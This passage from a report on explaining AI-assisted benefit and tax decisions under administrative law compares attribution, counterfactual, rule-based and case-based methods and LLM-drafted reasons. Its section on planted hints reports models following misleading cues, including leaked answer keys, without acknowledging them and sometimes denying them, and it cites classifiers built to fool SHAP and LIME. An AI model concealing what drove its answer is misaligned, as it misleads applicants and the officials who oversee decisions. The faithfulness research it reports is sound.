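If the family's postcode replaced the doctor's sentence in the worked example and the model's four confidence values stayed the same, the postcode would also score 0.875 for sufficiency and 0.75 for comprehensiveness. The formulas use only the model's probabilities, so the scores don't show whether a ground is lawful. The municipality could not lawfully refuse the benefit because of a postcode, however faithful the explanation was.

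Even a rationale that contains the right fact is incomplete as a legal reason. The doctor's sentence about nine months does not include the legal requirement that the illness last a year or more. A rationale is always a piece of the input, so it can quote and apply the rule only if the application does. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that interpretability is an insufficient standard for this field, and that authorities also need to be able to verify explanations legally.

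A faithful but unacceptable explanation is useful to an auditor because it shows what to investigate. An auditor could not tell from an F1 score of 0.77 that lawyers would reject most of the passages behind the predictions. If faithful rationales from a benefits classifier kept highlighting place names or dates, an auditor could change those details and run the model again. If the predictions changed, the classifier would be relying on a pattern that could fail when practice changes or another municipality adopts the classifier. If the predictions stayed the same, the auditor would have reason to suspect the method used to extract the rationales.

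However, rationales that look legally sound do not show that a model is fair. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a similar classifier on 9,000 human rights judgments and tried to reduce its bias by penalizing stereotypes in how it represented words. Differences between demographic groups did not shrink and accuracy stayed the same, but the sufficiency of the explanations worsened in all five training runs. Because the quality of explanations can change without fairness improving, an auditor who wants to know whether families in one district fare worse must compare outcomes across districts, even if every rationale cites a doctor's statement.

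## Do the standard explanation methods meet the legal criteria?

Most standard methods explain a classifier without examining its internal workings. Software varies the input, records the output and summarizes the pattern as attribution scores, counterfactuals or rules. Other methods look for the past cases behind an output. All of these methods describe the model, but the seven criteria for adequate reasons concern the decision. The epilepsy case, in which the family's postcode lowered the score, shows how far each method can still go toward meeting those criteria.

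### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this application's score and the average score:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

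The number of inputs is n, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. To find v(S), the software keeps the family's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the rest from other applications, and averages the resulting scores. φᵢ is the average change in v from adding input i, over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

Suppose the classifier uses only the school's report and the postcode. The average score is 60 out of 100 and the threshold is 50. One family's score is 48 with the report alone, 52 with the postcode alone, and 36 with both. The report lowers the score by 12 if it is added first (60 to 48) and by 16 if it is added second (52 to 36), so its average contribution is −14. The postcode lowers the score by 8 or 12, so its average contribution is −10. The two contributions add up to the whole drop from 60 to 36.

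LIME, one of the methods in the human rights study, creates many altered versions of the application, collects their scores and fits a linear formula to them. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different explanations.

Although the school's report is legitimate evidence, Parent A can't tell from the −14 attributed to it why a boy who takes part in most lessons is not seriously ill. An explanation would have to state the legal condition, interpret the word "serious" and compare the boy's situation with it. Even an accurate attribution contains none of these steps.

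Attribution scores may not even show which test a program applies. Suppose one program follows the law and gives one point only if an illness is both serious and long-term, while another gives half a point for each condition. For a child who meets both conditions, compared with one who meets neither, SHAP assigns 0.5 to each condition in both programs. SHAP averages what a condition adds over the two orders in which the conditions can be introduced. In the lawful program, "serious" adds nothing if it is introduced first and a full point if it is introduced second, so the average is 0.5. In the other program it always adds 0.5. The explanations are therefore identical, even though the lawful program gives no points for a serious but short illness and the other gives half a point.

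*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a 2017 article by Edwards and Veale that even accurate scores are not a meaningful explanation unless they help people challenge a decision, correct an error or raise an objection.

### Counterfactual explanations

An algorithm produces a counterfactual explanation by finding the smallest change to the application that moves the score across the threshold. Someone first has to define "smallest", for instance by deciding whether a different town is a bigger change than a different age. In the epilepsy case, the software might report that the score would have been 51 with another postcode.

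The Court of Justice mentioned counterfactual explanations as an option in a credit case, and they can expose wrong data. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that hers is already lower. However, the software might return a different counterfactual that is equally true but does not reveal the error. Huang and Grote therefore consider it easier and more reliable to show people their recorded data and ask them to check it.

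Counterfactuals can also mislead. Some describe impossible changes, such as a child being three years younger. Others change one fact but not the facts that depend on it, for example by doubling the number of seizures while leaving school attendance the same. Advice about what to change also makes less sense for benefits than for credit, because a borrower can pay off a debt, but a parent should not want their child to be sicker in order to qualify.

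A legally irrelevant change, such as the different postcode, cannot justify the refusal but can help the family challenge it. Huang and Grote point out that people who want a better result next time need to know what they can change, whereas people challenging a past decision often need to know about features they cannot easily change, such as ethnicity or age.

Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, so the municipality could tell Parent A about the school's report and leave out the postcode. Checking every suspect feature is laborious because features can matter in combination. Changing only an applicant's sex or only their ethnicity might not affect the result, while changing both reverses it. Three suspect features give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model with help from a case worker. They would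 limit the number of questions because unlimited questions could reveal the model itself or sensitive data.

### Extracted rules

The Anchors method searches for a short list of conditions under which the output stays the same in nearly all altered versions of an application. For example, the score might stay below 50 in 95 percent of the versions in which the school reports regular attendance and the family lives in the district. LORE, a similar method, adds rules that would produce the opposite result. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) considers rules particularly suitable for civil law systems, which rely mainly on statutes. A rule states the boundary between two outcomes, so readers don't have to infer it from examples.

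An official can compare such a rule with the statute and immediately see that the law contains no condition about districts. But a parent who finds the rule in a letter may mistake it for the law, when it only describes how the model behaves for applications similar to theirs.

### Similar past cases

A search for similar texts, like the one in the LEGALESE trial, doesn't reveal which old cases shaped a classifier's output. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, tried to find these cases. The obvious method is to delete one case from the training data, retrain the model and see how its result for the new case changes. With more than 8,000 training cases this would take far too long, so they estimated the effect with an influence score:

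influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the old case, z′ is the new one, and ℓ is the model's error on a case. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how that error changes with small changes in the parameters. The matrix H measures the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would shift if the old case counted for slightly more. A large positive or negative score means that the old case mattered for the new one.

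They applied this to BERT models that predicted human rights judgments, and compared the influential cases with the judges' precedents. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best result was 0.18, for earlier cases that involved the same legal claims and had the same outcome. For cases that the judges had cited, it was at most 0.013, although citations are so rare among all pairs of cases that this figure could not have been high. The models did especially badly with precedents that judges cite to explain why the new case is different. Models that predicted judgments better did not match the precedents better. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

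Past decisions still have one advantage over the other methods, because they contain legal reasoning that a caseworker can compare with the new case.

The table compares the four families with the criteria for adequate reasons.

| Criterion | Attribution | Counterfactual | Extracted rule | Past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No | No | No: a rule of the model | Yes, if the old decision cites it and the law is unchanged |
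| Decisive facts | Facts that moved the score | Facts whose change would reverse the output | Facts that hold the output in place | Another family's facts |
| Link | No | No: locates a boundary without justifying it | No: has the form of a legal rule but no authority | By analogy, after a caseworker compares the cases |
| Discretion | No | No | No | Only for the old case |
| Truthfulness | Varies with the method, and covers only the model | True of the model, but selective | Approximate | Similar text does not show reliance; influence scores estimate it |
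| Individual fit | Yes | Yes | Partly: covers a group of similar applications | Only after comparison |
| Intelligibility | Poor without help | Good, if the change makes sense | Good, if short | Good for caseworkers, harder for applicants |

### Tax fraud in Buenos Aires

Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain*, tested several of these methods on a real administrative task. With the Buenos Aires tax authority, they built a prototype that flags possible fraud in a tax on businesses' gross revenue.

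The authority supplied 6,465 anonymized real cases, of which 612 (9 percent) were fraudulent. The cases concerned restaurants in 2021, according to the conference slides *Exploring Explanation Methods in Tax AI* (Górski and Tyliński, 2023). To protect privacy, the team then generated 1,300 artificial cases that imitated the real ones, but with a much higher share of fraud (301 cases, or 23 percent). The team almost certainly built its models on these artificial cases, although the article's abstract describes a detector trained on real ones. The published results cover test sets of 150 honest and 45 fraudulent taxpayers, almost exactly 15 percent of each group in the artificial data. Training on artificial cases would also explain why the slides call the data synthetic.

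The models used seven facts about each taxpayer, such as whether labour costs matched declared sales. Most of the real cases matched another case on all seven facts, and some of these matching cases differed in whether fraud had occurred. Eight of the nine models were right in 59 to 66 percent of the test cases. A program that labelled every taxpayer honest would have been right in 77 percent, though it would have caught no fraud. The ninth model, a Bayesian rule list, is a chain of if-then rules, each with a probability of fraud. It was right in only 31 percent of cases, and in a typical run it flagged 132 of the 150 honest taxpayers.

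The team used SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals to explain a neural network, and also presented three models that people can in principle read directly, including the rule list. The lawyers in the team found the raw output generally incomprehensible, so their technical colleagues added plain-language descriptions. Without involving any taxpayers, two of the legal authors then rated each method from one to three plus signs for how easily taxpayers could understand it and how much it would help them contest a result.

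Some counterfactuals were bizarre. In one, the network predicted fraud when the authority knew that the taxpayer had not taken excessive deductions, but would have predicted no fraud if the authority had not known this. A taxpayer could do nothing with such an explanation, but an auditor should recognize it as a sign of a bad model.

LIME received the best ratings of the methods applied to the neural network, but Górski and colleagues thought it fell short of the minimum for direct use in tax decisions. The Bayesian rule list was the only method with top marks on both questions, but it was also the least accurate detector. The printed list also has obvious faults. Two of its conditions appear twice with different probabilities, although the second occurrence can never apply, and the list assigns a 98.1 percent probability of fraud to anyone who meets none of the conditions.

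Górski and colleagues left faithfulness out of the ratings because taxpayers and tax authorities have opposing interests, and research on how an authority might manipulate explanations was still at an early stage. They cite earlier work in which researchers designed a classifier so that SHAP and LIME would not reveal the real basis for its decisions.

### A ranking for the AI Act

Faithfulness counts for much more in Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They selected ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys cover, and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

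- Faithfulness: the explanation includes only factors that influenced the output, misses none of them, and covers the model's full rationale.
- Robustness: similar inputs produce similar explanations, and the explanations are hard to manipulate.
- Complexity: the explanation is short, or detailed, depending on what the law requires.

ChatGPT proposed the first scores, and Sovrano and colleagues changed all of them after checking the literature. They then decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The score for each group is Σ(λ × score) / Σλ, rescaled so that 5 becomes 1, and the final score is the average of the group scores. A method gets zero if it explains the wrong thing, such as general trends where the law requires an explanation of one decision.

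Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of an individual decision. This section applies the formula for that right to RuleSHAP, which extracts rules using SHAP scores, and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
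| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scores highest for the instructions and human oversight that Articles 13 and 14 require (0.84) and for the technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76). LIME scores lowest of the nine methods that qualify for Article 86, although the lawyers in the Buenos Aires study preferred it to SHAP. The two studies measured different things, and a taxpayer may find LIME's chart easy to use even if another run would produce a different one.

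The ranking of the methods stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary their own 1-to-5 scores in the same way, although the scores matter at least as much as the weights. They describe the results as indicators for choosing a method, not as proof of compliance.

The more serious limitation is that none of the seven properties concerns the legal rule, its link to the facts, or whether the affected person understands the explanation. SHAP's score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that it meets 80 percent of the legal requirements. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and SHAP provides neither. Other research seems to have similar gaps. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya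 and Marco Huber finds that most of the literature meant to bridge law and explainable AI fails to do so.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

People who challenge a decision need evidence of an error in their own case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors cannot provide this evidence, even if people are right about how the model should behave.

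Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved an almost identical application. If the two applications deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves the applicant's chances, when it should reduce them. The model's estimates are then wrong for some similar applications, though perhaps not for this one, and even a wrong estimate can lead to the right decision. Similarly, if Anchors produces a rule that contradicts a good reason for approval, this proves only that the model decides some similar cases wrongly. Most models make some mistakes, so none of this is enough to overturn the refusal.

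Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can be enough. The first is incorrect data, if the correct data would change the result. The second is relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as a new statement from a neurologist in the epilepsy case. The third is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, so they could have trained a different model that performs just as well overall. Suppose they train 100 such models, and 65 reject an application while 35 approve it. Either the 65 or the 35 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant, provided the data are correct.

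They interpret the GDPR as arguably giving people access to such evidence, including a chance to test a model with altered data, but only for solely automated decisions.

Their argument fits loans better than welfare benefits, because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while no later event will settle whether a child's epilepsy was "serious" in the legal sense. They also deliberately leave discrimination aside. In administrative law, an improper ground can make a decision unlawful even if the authority could have reached the same result on proper grounds, so a counterfactual about a postcode matters more than their analysis suggests.

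Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies reversing the decision. They developed the distinction for fully automated decisions, but it also suits Parent A's case. The finding that another postcode would have raised the score to 51 is a good reason for the municipality to review the application. Whether the family then receives the benefit depends on the medical evidence about the boy's seizures.

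## Can a language model write the reasons?

None of the standard explanation methods produces a legal reason, but a generative model can write one directly. Its letter can cite the statute, quote the doctor and answer the parent's arguments. Whether the letter gives the municipality's actual ground for the decision depends on how the caseworker uses the model. She may ask it to word a decision she has already made, to recommend a decision, or to explain another system's score.

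### Wording a decision that an official has made

Suppose the caseworker has read the file on the child with anxiety and decided to refuse. She types "not long-term, doctor expects nine months, law requires a year" and asks a language model for a letter. The reason is her own, and she can quickly check that the letter states it. The model can still introduce errors, for instance by citing a repealed provision, turning "probably" into a certainty, or adding a reason she never considered.

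Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, describes an error that is harder to spot, in which the major commercial models tend towards common law concepts even when the question concerns German or Polish law. This happens because English-language texts from common law countries probably dominate their training data. Huck therefore wants the authority to specify the applicable legal order, its hierarchy of rules and its methods of interpretation before the model writes anything.

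If the caseworker types only "refuse" and attaches the file, the model has to supply the reason for the refusal. In the epilepsy case it would probably choose the school's report, because that is the best evidence for a refusal. The letter might be legally correct and specific to the boy, yet the caseworker may have refused for another reason, or for no clear reason. The municipality could reduce this risk by requiring her to record her reason before the software generates any text.

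A municipality loses a check on its decisions when caseworkers stop writing the reasons themselves. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, point out that judges sometimes change their minds while drafting because they have to engage with the sources. Similarly, a caseworker who must write out why a boy with several seizures a month is not seriously ill may find that she can't. If a model writes the explanation for her, she may never notice the difficulty.

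### Recommending an outcome and explaining it

Suppose an official gives the model the whole case file and asks whether to refuse, and why. She can check the law and the facts in its answer as she would in any draft, but she cannot tell from reading it whether the stated reason produced the recommendation.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model cannot report how it produced an output. When a user asks for an explanation, the software runs the model again, and the model predicts a plausible continuation of the text, as it did the first time. The second run has no record of the parameters and internal values that produced the first output, so it cannot describe them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together makes no difference, because the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because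 they come from outside the process they appear to explain.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with a group of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and available in legal databases.

A model has no log of its own calculations to read from, but its explanations may still contain information. The second run uses the same parameters as the first, so whatever made the model sensitive to a doctor's forecast may also make it mention the forecast. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers gave one model's explanation to another model and asked it to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study. Models also benefited from privileged knowledge of themselves, which suggests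 that their explanations contain information an outside observer would lack.

Sarkar's argument also applies less directly to a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so these steps can affect the answer. According to the research review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), they tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the task. In other cases, models keep producing steps long after the answer is settled. Comparing nine months with a year is easy, so a model may not need its written steps for that part of the decision.

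Asking a model for reasons can also change its recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which asking for an explanation made models' answers less accurate. A municipality that tested a model's recommendations without explanations therefore could not assume that the error rate would stay the same once caseworkers asked for both.

### Experiments with planted hints

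Researchers began to test the faithfulness of written reasoning systematically in 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues removed or altered the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how they asked for an answer without reasoning, inserted errors, reworded the steps or replaced them with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same after the steps had become wrong or meaningless, it probably did not depend on them. The models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use the experimental designs.

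In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions outputs that denied there was any hint when one had demonstrably affected the answer.

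Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, a hint in the text made the model switch to the wrong answer. The sixth hint only reordered the options and rarely had an effect. Young then measured in two ways how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software counted any typical phrase, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgment and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

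| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data field marks this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key contains this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
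| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Some of these hints have counterparts in casework. A caseworker may mention that she is inclined to refuse, much like the professor who states an opinion, or the file may contain a classifier's score in a data field. The model could follow either one and then cite the school's report as the reason.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. For the professor's opinion, the two measures differ by 43 points, and no one labelled the cases by hand to check which is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice its result in 2025, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. An authority should therefore not treat a published rate as a fixed property of a model.

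Models also differed widely on the first measure, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of this variation (R² = 0.07). *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.87) between model size and performance, but on a different task, in which models had to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. A model may be good at finding such an edit and still leave an influence on its answer out of its reasoning.

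### What reaches the reader

The applicant normally sees only the letter, not the steps that the model wrote beforehand. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the preliminary steps and the final answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in both texts in 32.4 percent of cases, in neither in 11.8 percent, only in the steps in 55.4 percent, and only in the final answer in 0.5 percent. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases and never mentioned one in its final answer. A word search can miss paraphrases and count unrelated uses of a word like "source", but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the steps and the final answers.

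A municipality that keeps only the finished letter would therefore discard the text most likely to reveal an improper influence. If the supplier makes the model's preliminary steps available, the municipality should store them in the case file, though they too can be incomplete.

A refusal letter that doesn't mention the family's postcode is only weak evidence that the postcode didn't decide the case. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 refusals and the postcode decided 100 of them. Suppose also that a third of those 100 letters mention it, which is roughly the rate at which final answers mentioned the hints, and that no other letters do. Of the 967 letters that don't mention the postcode, 67 are for cases it decided. The absence of the postcode from a letter therefore lowers the probability that it decided the case only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

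Exam questions with false hints differ from benefit applications, so the municipality would need to test its own model on its own files. It could change the postcode in copies of old applications and record whether the recommendation changes (influence) and whether the explanation refers to the postcode (mention). *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two, the correlation between influence and mention:

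φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of files with both influence and mention, b those with influence only, c those with mention only, and d those with neither. Suppose the postcode changes the recommendation in 20 of 100 files, and the explanation mentions it in 10 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. Then φ = (10 × 72 − 10 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 18 × 82), or about 0.42. A value of 1 means that the explanations mention the postcode exactly when it changes the recommendation. The measure is stricter than an acknowledgement rate, which a model could raise to 100 percent by mentioning the postcode every time. The same paper bases a training method on this measure, rewarding a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its decision.

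A municipality with a hosted model can also run this test, because the test needs only inputs and outputs. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) similarly used suppliers' ordinary interfaces to test whether the steps written by 16 leading models, including closed ones, were necessary and sufficient for their answers.

### Explaining another system's score

The connection between reasons and decision is weakest when one system scores the application and a language model then writes the reasons. Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a disability benefit for which an applicant needs 100 points. An applicant who can walk normally loses 50 points, but one who needs a walker and can manage just 300 feet loses only 25. A caseworker could explain this rule, but a machine-learning system would find exceptions to the exceptions until nobody could say why an applicant had received a particular score.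 The authority might then train a language model on past decisions and have it write an opinion that supports the score.

In the epilepsy case, such a model would receive the boy's file and a low score, but no information that the postcode had lowered the score. It would therefore take a legal ground from the file and write that he takes part in most lessons. The letter could be legally correct and specific to him, but neither the classifier nor an official would have relied on that ground. If the model also received the classifier's attribution scores, it could report the postcode truthfully, but the letter would then disclose an unlawful ground instead of justifying the decision.

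Pasquale and Malgieri want to exclude such texts from official decisions. They argue that language models predict words and cannot apply law to facts, that they invent facts and reproduce bias, and that their explanations could hide how the scoring system really works. The first objection is weaker now. Huck, who is also critical of AI in public administration, accepts that a language model can produce methodologically correct and consistent legal arguments. But Pasquale and Malgieri would reject the explanations even if models became accurate and unbiased, because the reasons would still have no connection to what determined the score. Better models would not solve this problem and may make it worse by writing more convincing letters.

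Pasquale and Malgieri allow an exception for benefits that the authority grants. They would let a scoring system approve the clearest and most urgent claims without written reasons, but never let it refuse a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility. The US Social Security Administration already uses text-matching software to find applicants who name certain very serious diseases, so that it can process their claims sooner. In a cohort of about 1.04 million applicants for disability insurance, 36 percent were approved at first and 59 percent in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were entitled to.

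This exception fits Danish law quite well, since a fully favourable decision needs no written grounds, but it does not remove the problem of bias. If the postcode lowers the score, families in that district would wait for a caseworker, without a letter explaining why, while similar families elsewhere received their money at once.

### When an official adopts the draft

Courts and authorities already have to deal with generated reasons. A Colombian judge used ChatGPT for part of a ruling on an autistic child's right to health. Germany's federal government has been testing autonomous AI agents in 17 municipalities since March 2026, including for naturalization and social benefits.

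If no official takes a meaningful part in the decision, there is a strong argument that generated text cannot satisfy the duty to give reasons. Nobody at the authority has considered the stated grounds, and the text does not reliably show what determined the outcome.

If an official checks the model's draft against the file and the law, considers whether another outcome would be better, and is convinced, she can adopt the reasons as her own, even if she doesn't change a word. Judges do something similar when they accept a lawyer's argument. From then on, it matters why she was convinced, and the model's calculations explain only why she had the text sooner. A draft is also easier to review than a score, because she can check its legal and factual statements one by one.

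An official does not adopt a generated draft's reasons merely by signing it. Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to give the grounds that "moved" it to its decision. Huck argues that an official who signs a generated draft without substantive review meets this requirement in form only, since the letter does not contain the grounds that moved a human being. Huck also says the letter must explain in legal terms how the AI's recommendation influenced the decision. Asking the model which criteria it had used would not be enough. On the more permissive view, the letter need not mention the model if the official has really adopted its reasons.

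Both views depend on whether the caseworker reviewed the draft, which a court cannot tell from the letter alone because a carefully reviewed draft and an unread one may be identical. Huck notes that German procedural law does not specify which prompts, model versions or other settings an authority must record, so a court may have little besides the letter to examine. An authority could gather evidence of review by putting errors in some drafts on purpose, telling caseworkers that it does so, and counting how many errors they catch before any letter goes out. If they caught only 12 of 40 false medical dates, the authority could hardly claim that they adopt the reasons they sign.

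The caseworker could also ask for two drafts, one refusing the application and one approving it. Sarkar recommends something similar, using generated explanations as arguments for and against an answer to prompt the user to think. In the epilepsy case, a good model could probably write a convincing letter for either outcome. Seeing both would remind the caseworker that a persuasive refusal is not evidence that the boy's illness is mild, and that she still has to weigh his seizures against his school attendance.

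### Choosing between anonymous drafts

Olsen and colleagues propose an administrative Turing test in which a reviewer gets two anonymous drafts, one written by an official and the other by an algorithm. The test is meant to hold machines to the standard that the law already sets for people.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed a similar standard for courts. Under his "Modified John Henry Test", a court could use AI-written opinions if they were indistinguishable from those of expert judges. Pasquale and Malgieri object that the law keeps changing, so nobody knows how long a passing result remains valid, and judges might have to keep reviewing the model. The administrative version largely avoids this objection because it runs continuously and compares each machine draft with a new human one.

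A blind comparison is good at revealing poor drafts, because a senior official would notice if a draft cited the wrong section, ignored the parent's arguments or was unclear. But it also favours persuasive drafts, even if the ground they state is not the real ground for the decision, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

The procedure could strengthen this tendency over time, because the final decisions go back into the data from which the algorithm learns. If senior officials often prefer letters that describe a school report in confident detail, even when the medical evidence is uncertain, later drafts would imitate that confidence. The authority could limit the problem by having the senior official check both drafts against the file before choosing, and by recording separately which one was correct and which was better written.

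### Checking a letter with formal logic

Software can check part of a letter without being swayed by its style. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, and first released it in December 2025. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network, here a language model, with explicit logic. It works in four steps:

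1. Vocabulary: software divides the CalFresh regulations into provisions and extracts terms such as "household" and "gross income". It merges two terms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.85.
2. Rules: OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, translates each provision into a logical rule, which the system stores with its citation. The income rule becomes Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Applicant_Eligible)).
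3. Case: the same model translates the reason in the authority's letter into a rule of this kind, and the system adds the facts and the outcome.
4. Verdict: a program called a solver looks for a way to make all these statements true together. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if there is one and UNSAT if there is none. For UNSAT, it also lists a small set of legal rules involved in the contradiction.

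In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the limit was $2,082. The solver returned SAT. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason. The solver returned UNSAT and identified section 63-409.111, the income rule.

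They did the same with 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, which gave them 100 tests. According to the results for each category, the system classified 98 of them correctly, and both errors concerned student status. It was less precise at identifying the rule involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If its list always contained the right rule, a score of 0.51 would mean that it listed about three rules for each correct one.

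The test was easy, however. Real letters rarely approve a benefit while giving a reason to refuse it. A language model is more likely to overlook an exception or misstate a fact, and the experiment included no such errors. In the San Diego example, the income figures and the legal rule already contradict the outcome "eligible", so the solver would have returned UNSAT even if the letter had given no reason. The result shows that the system can detect a wrong outcome, but does not establish whether it can also detect a bad explanation.

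SAT is also a weak result, since it means only that the solver found no contradiction. The man in San Diego had argued that someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count as income. The example's rule compares his total income with the limit, so it does not cover that argument.

A stricter check would give the solver the legal rules and only the facts stated in the letter, then add the opposite outcome and test for a contradiction. In the case of the anxious child, the letter states that the illness will last nine months and that there is no permanent impairment. Adding the claim that the parents qualify produces a contradiction, because the law requires a year or more, so the stated facts are enough to justify the refusal. A letter that mentions only an "overall assessment" would produce no contradiction, which would show that its reasons are insufficient.

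Neither version can decide whether the boy's epilepsy is serious, which is the point in dispute. Someone has to enter "serious" or "not serious" as a fact. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formal rules cannot fully capture open standards and discretion. Their system also checks only the stated reason, so a refusal that cites school attendance would pass even if the decision was based on the postcode.

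### What a citation proves

Many systems let a language model cite its sources. Software searches a collection of statutes, guidance and old decisions for passages related to the case and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes a letter that refers to them. Sarkar counts such references among the "true explanations", because they rely on mechanisms and authorities outside the model.

If the search software creates the link to a document, the caseworker knows that the document exists, unlike the invented cases in the New York lawyers' brief. She can open it and compare it with the letter. A log of the search also shows which passages the model received, but not which of them affected its recommendation. As the experiments with hints showed, information in a prompt can change an answer without appearing in the explanation. A model can also cite a passage that made no difference to its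 recommendation.

A real source may not support the sentence that cites it, or may no longer reflect the law. The decision about the premature baby, for example, was made under an earlier version of the rules. A letter could quote it accurately to show that a risk of illness is not enough, but the caseworker would still have to check whether that holds under the executive order of August 2025.

Readers also cannot tell from a citation what the search missed. A letter may correctly cite the doctor's March statement that the anxiety will last nine months, even though the same file contains a newer statement that it will last fifteen months.

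## How do lawyers, caseworkers and technical researchers agree on criteria?

A refusal letter can cite real sources and still be inadequate, so an authority that wants help from a model needs criteria for acceptable explanations. No profession can write these criteria alone. Lawyers know what statutes and rulings require, caseworkers know which letters tend to be upheld on appeal, and technical researchers know what a system can record and compute.

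### Why nobody can read the criteria off a statute

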